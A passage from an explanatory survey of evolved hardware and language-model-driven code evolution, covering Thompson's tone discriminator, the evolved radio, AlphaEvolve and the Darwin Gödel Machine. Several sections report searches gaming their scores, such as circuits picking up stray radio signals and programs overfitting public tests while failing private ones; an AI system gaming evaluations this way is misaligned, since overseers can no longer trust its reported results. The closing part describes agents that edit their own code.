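| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very odd waveforms |
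| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

An engineer would be unlikely to plan the route the search took. By generation 1,100 it had produced a tidy response to the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 1,400 that response was gone, and later the high and low outputs swapped. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000, with no further visible change. Testing fifty circuits for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

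### How the evolved circuit worked

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output is nearly always at one extreme or the other. Digital engineers follow rules that keep gates at these extremes, such as letting feedback loops act only at fixed moments so that signals have time to settle. Thompson imposed no such rules, and the evolved circuit had many feedback loops that ran freely. At generation 220, part of its output was oscillating faster than the chip could switch between logical values. The score required a digital output but did not restrict how the circuit produced it.

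To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one at a constant value, and left it fixed if performance did not suffer. This left 32 cells that could not be fixed without harming performance, including some with no connected path to the output. Fixing most of these unconnected cells had only a slight effect, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. But fixing one of them degraded the circuit severely, even though the result of its logical operation was not sent to any other part of the circuit. Thompson suspected interference through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

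Later measurements partly explained the circuit's behaviour. All activity in the circuit stops while its input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the circuit responds correctly to the length of the pulse. The unconnected cells lie beside the path of signals whose exact delay matters. A simulation of the circuit failed to tell the tones apart, as did a copy built from separate chips. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe the timing mechanism as a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge.

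The circuit also worked on frequencies it had never been tested on. At the temperature of the original run, its output stayed high for anything above 4.5 kHz and low for anything below 1.6 kHz. Heating or cooling the chip shifted these limits. At 43 °C the output began to flicker for the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5 °C it flickered for the 1 kHz tone. The circuit worked perfectly within the range of about ten degrees in which the population had evolved.

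Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit therefore depended on the patch of silicon where it evolved, but the population still had enough variety to adapt quickly. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, so that evolution would favour circuits that worked on all of them.

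Thompson points out that designing such a circuit on paper would mean solving equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts, limiting how the parts can affect one another, and building larger parts out of smaller ones. Evolution needs none of these limits, because circuits are selected only by their measured results. Thompson thinks the evolved circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, but admits that a genius might prove this wrong. However, the evolved circuit lacks the limits that allow an engineer to say what each part is for.

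### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell's experiment shows that a circuit can depend even more on its surroundings. Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor and a resistor, but he left out capacitors because large ones are hard to fit on a chip. An "evolvable motherboard" connected the transistors through a grid of programmable analogue switches, and a computer scored each circuit by measuring its output.

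Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. The final fitness function therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise:

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency raises the score of a steady signal. The score used 20 samples over two milliseconds. A circuit with an output below 60 Hz scored only *a*, which kept it from getting credit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

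Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency jumped around. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that these signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance the receiver needed. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a hand came near.

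The working oscillators also had odd dependencies. One stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After the computer reloaded it, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. Replacing transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and stopped working when Layzell disconnected it.

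Bird and Layzell see an advantage in this. A programmer who simulates the evolution of sensors has to decide beforehand which features of the world can affect them, so the simulation cannot produce sensors that respond to anything else. A physical experiment does not have this limit. They knew of only one earlier device that had built new sensors in a comparable way. In 1958 Gordon Pask placed electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where metal threads grew between them, and rewarded useful growth with more current. In about half a day the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

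The same openness makes it hard to write a safe fitness function. Layzell anticipated one outside signal, the mains hum, and blocked it with a 60 Hz limit, but that limit did not block radio signals. No one could have checked the score against every possible influence, because no complete list of them exists.

### NASA's evolved antennas

Engineers at NASA got more useful results from a much narrower search. In 2006 the agency launched three small satellites on its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which needed an antenna with a wide beam and a wide frequency range. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) describes how the team first chose a single-wire design, based on experience with wire antennas. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the best shape, using software that simulated how each candidate would radiate.

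The team tried two encodings, a tree-shaped program that built the antenna, much as in Koza's genetic programming, and a list of numbers. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the best antenna from each beat the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The initial design took about ten hours of computing time, according to SpaceNews. Designing and building the evolved antenna took about three person-months, compared with five for the conventional one, partly because the evolved antenna did not need an extra circuit to adjust the phase of the signal.

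When the mission's planned orbit changed, the antenna requirements changed too. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the engineers mostly had to change the fitness functions and had a new design within weeks. In a separate project, the same laboratory evolved one antenna element that met the specifications for two types of element on a communications satellite. Its measured performance agreed well with the simulation.

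The ST5 antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and Hornby, Globus and colleagues doubt that an expert would have come up with it. But only its shape is strange. Engineers chose what kind of object it would be, and their simulator contained the physics that governs such objects. They could therefore predict how the antenna would perform without knowing why evolution had put a bend in a particular place. Thompson could not predict his tone discriminator's performance this way, because nobody had a model that included whatever the circuit was using.

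### De Garis and the CAM-Brain project

In 1993, at the ATR research laboratories near Kyoto, Hugo de Garis set the goal of evolving an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. De Garis called the method "evolutionary engineering".

The CAM-Brain project combined evolution with hand design. Evolution would produce thousands of modules, each a small neural network. People would specify each module's job and decide how to connect the modules into a brain. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe each module as a cube of 13,824 cells. The cells form a cellular automaton, in which every cell follows simple rules and exchanges signals only with its immediate neighbours. The genotype gives each cell a growth instruction, such as "go straight", "turn left" or "split". Neurons send out growth signals that turn blank cells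 into branches, which carry pulses between neurons. Once the network has grown, the machine feeds it a train of pulses and compares its output with a target signal.

Evolving one module could take 60,000 such trials. On CAM-8, a machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, this took up to 69 minutes, so a brain of 10,000 modules would have needed about 500 days. Michael Korkin's company, Genobyte, built a faster machine from 72 Xilinx FPGAs. It could update up to 152 billion cells per second. According to the project's paper, it would evolve a module in about a second, but the paper's figures imply five to seven seconds for the longest runs. The machine could hold 32,768 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, or about 37.7 million neurons. Each neuron simply added and subtracted one-bit pulses and fired when the total reached a threshold, so the neuron count is a poor measure of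 what such a brain could do.

The first brain was supposed to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors. The team chose a kitten partly because journalists and funders could see whether it behaved like one. A real robot moves far too slowly to test thousands of controllers, so the team planned to evolve the movement modules in a software simulation. De Garis and colleagues called this a "necessary evil" because it partly defeated the purpose of the fast hardware, which could speed up the neural network but not the simulated body. They hoped that most modules would deal with things other than movement.

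De Garis argued that people could build an evolved brain without understanding it, because evolution can produce a complicated function when people know only the desired input and output. De Garis and colleagues also expected that digital circuits evolved on their machine would probably be too complex for people to design, debug or even understand. In *An artificial brain*, De Garis and Korkin (2001) presented this complexity as the attraction of the method, since evolved circuits could go beyond the limits of human engineers.

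Thompson's experiment supports the first part of this for a small task. The difficulty is that the desired input and output must be known. That is easy for one of the project's examples, a module that receives a constant signal and outputs half its value, but nobody can write down the correct output signal for most of what a kitten does, let alone a person. De Garis's approach would still have required people to divide a mind into thousands of functions, provide a target for each and work out the connections. The team described designing the kitten's brain as its greatest research challenge.

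The project ended before anyone could learn whether this would work. *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) reposts de Garis's own bitter account. Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels where de Garis had moved, bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. At first it overloaded the building's power supply. Then Starlab fell behind with its payments, and the hardware's designer switched the machine off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for only about a month. He wrote that it did evolve modules in a few seconds, but that building brains would have to wait for a second generation of machines.

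Four machines existed, including Genobyte's own in Boulder, Colorado. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself* reports that Genobyte's machine had 74.5 million artificial neurons and that Guinness listed it as the world's most complex artificial brain. De Garis's account gives only one side of a quarrel about money, but it is good evidence that the project's failure was not due to someone testing an evolved brain and finding it unintelligent. The failure is therefore weak evidence against evolving a brain in hardware. The project also produced almost no evidence in favour, since its published results are individual modules that do simple things.

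### Why the field shrank

Whitley and colleagues blame the decline of on-chip evolution mainly on Xilinx discontinuing its XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments. Xilinx had published what every bit in the series did, and the design prevented a random bitstream from damaging the chip. Manufacturers began to keep their bitstream formats secret and to encrypt them, for reasons of cost and security, so researchers could no longer control individual cells and wires. Some researchers built their own chips. The European Institute for Neuromorphic Computing's *evolvable hardware* page describes one from Heidelberg with 256 transistors, where the computer could set each transistor's dimensions and connections. Few other groups had access to such chips.

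Other researchers have blamed slow tests and the difficulty of evolving anything large. Whitley and colleagues regard these as explanations after the fact, and say that nothing had shown on-chip evolution to be a dead end. But the loss of the XC6200 can explain only why Thompson's work stopped, not why the rest of the field failed to scale. Researchers who evolved digital circuits in simulation did not need the chip, and they also failed to evolve large circuits. According to Vasicek, the largest digital circuits evolved directly from gates in the field's first two decades had a few dozen gates and around 20 inputs. Vasicek calls an industrial circuit complex if it has at least a hundred inputs and thousands of gates.

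Adding one bit to each input number makes a multiplier much harder to evolve. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has eight inputs and so 256 possible input patterns. For two 5-bit numbers there are 1,024 patterns, so each test takes four times as long, and the circuit needs about twice as many gates. Vasicek reports that the search also needs more than 170 times as many tests. Together, these increases mean that evolving the larger multiplier takes nearly 700 times as much computation.

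Testing only a sample of the patterns does not solve the problem. Vasicek warns that if the score leaves out even a single pattern, evolution is likely to find a circuit that does something else entirely. A complete test of a circuit with a hundred inputs would need about 10³⁰ patterns.

Vasicek and a colleague, Sekanina, avoided lengthy testing by using evolution for an easier task, shrinking a circuit that already worked. After each mutation, verification software checked whether the new circuit was logically equivalent to its parent, examining only the parts that the mutation could have affected. In a later study of 100 real circuits, the largest with 16,158 gates, 15-minute runs removed an average of 34% of the gates. But the runs produced more than 180 invalid candidates for each acceptable one, so about 99.5% of the running time went on unusable circuits. Vasicek considers this inefficiency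 a severe, unsolved problem.

Critics objected that the method needs a correct circuit to begin with. Vasicek replies that ordinary design software does too, because engineers normally supply a working description and let the software optimise it. This is a reasonable defence of the method as engineering, but it concedes that the circuit's function comes from a person and that evolution contributes a more compact way of performing it. The method therefore doesn't show that evolution could create something nobody knows how to design.

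Portability was also a problem, because manufacturers want a design that works on every copy of a chip, and a circuit that depends on the defects of one copy does not. Whitley and colleagues say this is why simulation dominates the field. They also describe an exception in which fitting each chip individually is useful. In 2006 a Japanese group used a genetic algorithm to adjust the clock timing of finished chips to correct manufacturing errors. Engineers had designed the circuits, and the algorithm only tuned each copy.

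### Modern chips and other materials

On-chip evolution became possible again after the engineers Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser worked out the bitstream format of the iCE40, a cheap FPGA from Lattice Semiconductor, and presented their results in 2015. Whitley and colleagues used the format to evolve a population of 50 circuits on a modern chip. They first rewarded large changes in the output voltage, to show that the method still worked. They then evolved an oscillator, following another of Thompson's early experiments, and scored each circuit by 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n is the number of pulses measured in a second.

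The best oscillator reached the maximum score in about 75 generations, even though its voltage stayed high with dips at irregular intervals and its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz between measurements. The score depended only on the number of pulses, not their spacing. When the researchers loaded the circuit onto three other chips of the same model, it produced no output on two and a completely different frequency on the third. At 62 °C its frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and it recovered when the chip cooled. The researchers' hand-designed oscillator ran on all four chips tested, at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. The evolved circuit was far more sensitive to the differences that exist between chips of the same model.

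Loading a circuit took Whitley's team about 3.5 seconds, which made experiments slow. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a system that could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often as earlier approaches. The system was used to evolve a tone discriminator on an iCE40, repeating Thompson's experiment a quarter of a century later. In *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) removed redundant data from the bitstream, which they calculate would save more than 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 reconfigurations, about the size of Thompson's. These advances make the old experiments faster and easier to repeat, but the circuits are still about as simple as they were in the 1990s.

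In 2002 Julian Miller and Keith Downing proposed "evolution in materio", which replaces the chip with a piece of material. A computer applies voltages or other signals to the material and evolves the settings that make it compute something useful. The approach is appealing because the material responds almost at once and nobody has to understand how. *Evolution in Materio* cites a 2004 experiment that produced a tone discriminator in liquid crystal. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) concludes that the approach has worked with several types of material, but mainly on small problems or simple functions such as logic gates.

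A later project used the surface of shallow water as a reservoir, a physical system whose complicated response to an input makes the input easier to classify. *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution* (2023) reports evolving the settings in a simulation and leaves real water for later work. Simulation makes the experiment easier to run but restricts evolution to the physics in the simulator, the restriction that Thompson and Layzell had removed.

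*SPECS* (2026) is further still from Thompson's approach. It evolves analogue circuits in simulation, choosing both the components' values and how they connect. Its method comes from NEAT, an algorithm for evolving neural networks that starts with small networks, adds parts gradually, and groups similar candidates into species. Wiring rules keep every candidate valid throughout the run, so the search never produces the sort of circuit that made Thompson's experiment famous.

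Language models have entered the field through the software that engineers use to design chips. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code, has contributed a change to one of Google's chip designs. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) applies the same idea to FPGAs. Once an engineer has specified a circuit, a program chooses which cells hold its parts and which wires connect them. Several language-model agents plan, write and review changes to that program, and the system tests the changes on circuits with between 37,000 and 167,000 basic elements. These circuits are thousands of times larger than the ones researchers used to evolve gate by gate, but evolution now changes the software that lays them out instead of designing the circuits themselves.

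## Evolution with a language model proposing the changes

Around 2023, researchers began to replace the random mutation of classical genetic programming with edits by large language models. The model receives a program and its score and writes a modified version. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm stays the same.

Using a language model to propose changes removes one of the obstacles that kept evolved programs small. Random mutation rarely produces a whole working loop at once, but a language model can write one in a single edit and adjust the lines that depend on it. However, writing an edit with a model takes far longer than making a random change, so these systems usually test fewer candidates and need each one to be more promising.

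*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why the trade can be worthwhile. Suppose the task is to draw a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four links. A traditional search adds and removes links one at a time and easily gets stuck on an irregular network that no single change improves. The best network is highly regular, and a short program can generate it, while most of the irregular networks where a search gets stuck may have no such short description. Searching among programs that draw networks, instead of among the networks themselves, therefore favours the regular ones.

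### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced the forerunner, FunSearch, in 2023. It kept a database of programs and used some of the high-scoring ones to prompt a language model to write another. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain grid with no three in a line. It also found better rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible.

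AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. The comparison below uses its white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), and the PushGP benchmark runs described earlier.

| | PushGP | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random insertions and deletions | Small language model trained on code | Some of the strongest models available |
| What evolves | A few dozen instructions at most | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
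| Candidates in a run | Up to 300,000 | Millions | Thousands |
| Information behind each change | None | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions, papers |

FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models, whereas AlphaEvolve works better with better ones. AlphaEvolve also allows around 100 hours of computing to test each candidate, while FunSearch had to score one within about 20 minutes on a single processor.

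### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve runs automatically once the user has supplied a starting program and written an evaluator. The program must be complete but may be very crude, and the user marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The evaluator serves as the fitness function and may return more than one score.

Scored programs go into an archive, which has to keep good programs without letting them displace all the others. AlphaEvolve's archive combines ideas from two older methods. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a short program competes only with other short ones. An island model keeps several separate populations that occasionally exchange members.

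Each cycle begins when AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from the archive, along with a few others as inspiration. It combines these programs, their scores and the user's instructions into a prompt. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version that classified 79.6% of images correctly and the current version, which classifies 86.2% correctly. AlphaEvolve instructs the language model to improve the current version by writing search-and-replace edits, each giving the exact lines to find and their replacements.

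In the example, the model's output describes the network as too small. One edit replaces the network's three main blocks with six, and another swaps the training method for a variant that discourages large parameters. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent program, and the evaluator trains the resulting classifier and measures its accuracy. The new program then joins the archive with its scores and may become a parent in a later cycle. Since the prompt includes several programs, the model can also combine ideas from them, as crossover was meant to do.

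Most candidates are poor, so the evaluator can start with easy tests and run the ones that need more computation only on programs that pass. A second language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. The original version of AlphaEvolve used two models to write edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and wrote most of them, while Gemini 2.0 Pro was slower but made better suggestions.

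For mathematics, the evolved program is usually a search procedure instead of an answer. AlphaEvolve gives each candidate program the best answer found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that searches through millions of possibilities. The best procedures early in a run tend to make large, rough improvements, while the best ones later tend to make fine adjustments.

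### Results inside Google

AlphaEvolve's most valuable early result was a rule for Google's data centres. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines, has to avoid stranding resources, which happens when a machine runs out of memory while much of its processor is idle, or the reverse. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine the score

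−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. A job that needs 20% of each gives a score of −2.4. One that needs 10% of the processor and 40% of the memory gives −4.75.

AlphaEvolve developed the rule from the one already in use and tested candidates in a simulator using records of past workloads. Google then checked the best candidate on recent data that the search had not used, and deployed it across all its data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues report that Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour. The rule can also do little harm, because it only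 ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

A second project sped up the training of Gemini itself. Large matrix multiplications run faster when software divides them into tiles that suit the chip, and the best division depends on the matrices' shapes. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tiles that made one important operation 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The search used half of the shapes, leaving the other half for testing the result. The work took days instead of the months engineers had needed. AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of attention, the central operation in most language models, 32% faster.

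AlphaEvolve made a small contribution to chip design. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google checked that the circuit still worked, then put the change into a forthcoming chip. Software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

In all these projects, people chose what to improve, supplied a working version and limited the search to one component. Vasicek shrank working circuits in the same way, but language models can now improve software that expert teams have worked on for years.

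### Results in mathematics

Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices uses 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works on large matrices, by dividing them into blocks and treating each block as a number, so the saving recurs each time the blocks are themselves divided. The search began with a standard optimisation program, and 15 successive edits produced the winning version. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes in all.

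Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems and report that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. One of the improvements was on the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record had been 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593.

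Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, then ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and published the failures along with the successes. It usually rediscovered the best known answer and sometimes improved on it. Preparing a problem took a few hours on average. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, another Google system, Deep Think, proved that it worked, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

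One of their experiments shows how much the result can depend on a few words from the user. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. On a grid of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets of roughly that kind, and eventually several that matched the known result.

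The system did much better when its user knew the subject of the problem. In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues judged that it was best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and probably the wrong tool for a problem that needed a deep new idea. It also needed a score that rose smoothly as candidates improved. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, counting the touching pairs worked less well than measuring the distances between the cylinders. Thompson had the same difficulty when he first scored his circuits only as right or wrong.

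### AlphaEvolve in 2026

A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a tool in regular use. Google's engineers used it to design new AI chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken months. It cut the excess data written by Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%. It also improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, reducing one class of error by 30%. For a problem in running electricity grids, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also designed quantum processor circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

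Google released AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), collects results from early users. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic made its warehouse routes 10.4% shorter than those from a system it had already optimised. Google chose these examples to sell a product, so they show what the method can do but are little evidence of how often it fails.

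Customers have to write their own evaluators, and the search will exploit whatever an evaluator fails to measure. InfoQ (2026), reporting on the release, quotes a practitioner who thinks the language models get the attention when the results mostly come from very well designed environments for them to work in. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, supports this view. It found that experts worked for many months to discover constraints they had not stated and scores that led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report a few hours, but that is the time to set a problem up, and much of the work may come after users see from the first results what they forgot to ask for.

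### What the edits change

A run's score can rise because it has invented a new method or because it has adjusted the numbers in an old one, and the score alone can't show which. To find out, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded everything that happened in 121 runs of 100 steps each. They used four publicly available systems similar to AlphaEvolve, five language models and 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. Their collection, EvoTrace, contains 10,672 different programs.

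Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine types, and people checked a sample of 200. The most common type was tuning, or changing constants such as a step size or the number of repetitions, though it was not the type most likely to improve a program's score. The odds of a better score were about 1.6 times as high for edits that made a program more efficient or changed its overall design. They were 3.6 times as high for edits that added an outside software library, although this was the only label that failed the human check.

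To see how much tuning alone could achieve, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs, froze their structure, and let a standard optimiser adjust the constants, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program equalled or beat the best one evolution had produced by the end of the run. In the most extreme case, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning an intermediate program brought the score to 0.886. On these mathematical tasks, the later part of a run often did what an ordinary optimiser can do with much less computation. However, tuning could not have produced the program structures it relied on, which evolution had already found.

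The runs also often restored code they had deleted. About 30% of the lines of code that edits added were identical to lines deleted by earlier edits in the same lineage, typically about five steps before. This share grew during the run in 118 of the 121 runs. Most of the budget went on branches that did not lead to the final winner, which typically had only four to six ancestors between it and the starting program. Such dead ends are normal in evolution, but restoring deleted code is easier to avoid because the system has a record of what it tried.

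Some of the gains did not carry over to unseen tests. The programming contests' public tests guided the search, but private tests decide a contestant's rating. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked, meaning that their programs improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones. On one problem, the OpenEvolve system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 although its public score rose. PushGP's programs also failed on unseen cases, so a better variation operator does not remove the problem.

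Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 moments when a run had set a new best score, and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs nearly always ran and typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score. Such a breakthrough depends less on a lucky mutation than it would in classical genetic programming, because the model could already produce much of the improvement once the prompt contained the right earlier programs.

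### Simple baselines

If the language model contributes so much, the evolutionary algorithm around it may matter less than its designers suppose. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with two simple methods. The first asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of the programs from the previous round that ran without failing and asking for new ones. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as the basis for new ones.

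They compared these with ShinkaEvolve on nine of the mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, allowing each method $20 of model calls per problem. Independent sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a much smaller budget. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, so these counts could easily have been different. On the kissing problem, all three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres, reaching only 402 to 438.

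The prompts and problem formulations that people supplied affected the results more than the search method did. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert advice, such as where to place the larger circles. The system reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a bare description of the problem. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and the other methods had all improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

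These findings seem to conflict with the AlphaEvolve white paper, but the two studies removed different parts of the evolutionary process. Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time, and performance fell clearly on both tasks they tried. The method that samples in rounds still lets programs build on earlier ones and drops only the preference for high-scoring parents. Together, the results suggest that building on earlier attempts helps, especially on hard problems, and that elaborate rules for choosing parents add little in short runs. Neither study shows how useful those rules are in runs as long as AlphaEvolve's largest.

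### Variation by experiment

Two systems from October 2026 improve the step that proposes changes. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that most edits alter small details. The system looks for ideas that separate good programs from bad ones, such as a particular way of refining a solution, then has the model add or remove that idea in programs of different kinds. On 11 mathematical tasks it beat both ShinkaEvolve and sampling in rounds in most settings, and needed as little as a fifth of the budget. Chen, Liu and colleagues also prove that a search can reach a point where its results no longer reveal which idea matters. If every surviving program contains the same two ideas, their scores can't show which one is responsible, so the search has to keep testing programs that contain only one.

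Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, let the model run experiments before it submits a candidate. Each population has its own language-model agent, which has a memory of the whole run, writes its own test scripts and chooses what to investigate. They measured what the experiments contribute by comparing the system with an otherwise identical version that could not run them.

One task was bin packing, with items of size 20 to 100 arriving one at a time and bins that hold 150. The starting rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. In one run, the agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where Best Fit wasted room. It found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would eventually waste, and wrote a rule that puts each item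 in the bin whose expected waste falls the most. For an item of size s, this is the bin where U(L) − U(L − s) is largest. This first submission cut the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.55% to 5.39% on test sequences the agent had never seen.

By the end of their runs, agents that could experiment had an average excess of 2.9% to 4.1% on a standard set of unseen problems, depending on the language model. OpenEvolve and the version without experiments both averaged 5.0% to 5.6%, and the rule FunSearch had found averaged 5.3%. Results were similar on a second task, scheduling jobs on machines. In five of six comparisons, the experimenting agents needed at most 20 official tests to reach the quality that OpenEvolve reached in 180 steps.

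Peng and colleagues also tested whether the systems could recover known equations from data. AgenticEvolve recovered the structure of 11 of 12, counting those with negligible extra terms. The version without experiments recovered six, and PySR, a classical genetic programming system, recovered one. Each method ran only once per equation, but the gap between AgenticEvolve and PySR is large, and fitting formulas to data has long been one of genetic programming's strengths.

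In AgenticEvolve, the variation operator is an agent that guesses why a program fails, tests the guess, and only then submits a program. Selection among submitted programs still happens, but it has less influence on the result because the agent has already discarded many possibilities by its own judgment.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The systems described so far improve programs that do other tasks, such as packing bins. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions, tools and a procedure for using them. An agent that can edit software can therefore edit this code too, which brings back Schmidhuber's idea of evolving the method of modification along with the programs.

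Schmidhuber had also described a theoretical "Gödel machine", which would rewrite any part of itself after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for most practical changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It makes the change, runs the new agent on a set of programming tasks, and records the score.

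The first agent could do little more than run commands and edit files. In each cycle the system picks a parent from an archive, and a language model reads the records of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to add it. The new agent joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The chance of picking agent i as a parent is proportional to

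1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is the share of tasks that it solved and nᵢ is the number of its offspring. The first factor favours good agents and the second favours those that the system has rarely tried. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and already has nine offspring is about as likely to be picked as one that solves 20% and has none. Weak agents thus keep some chance of starting a successful line.

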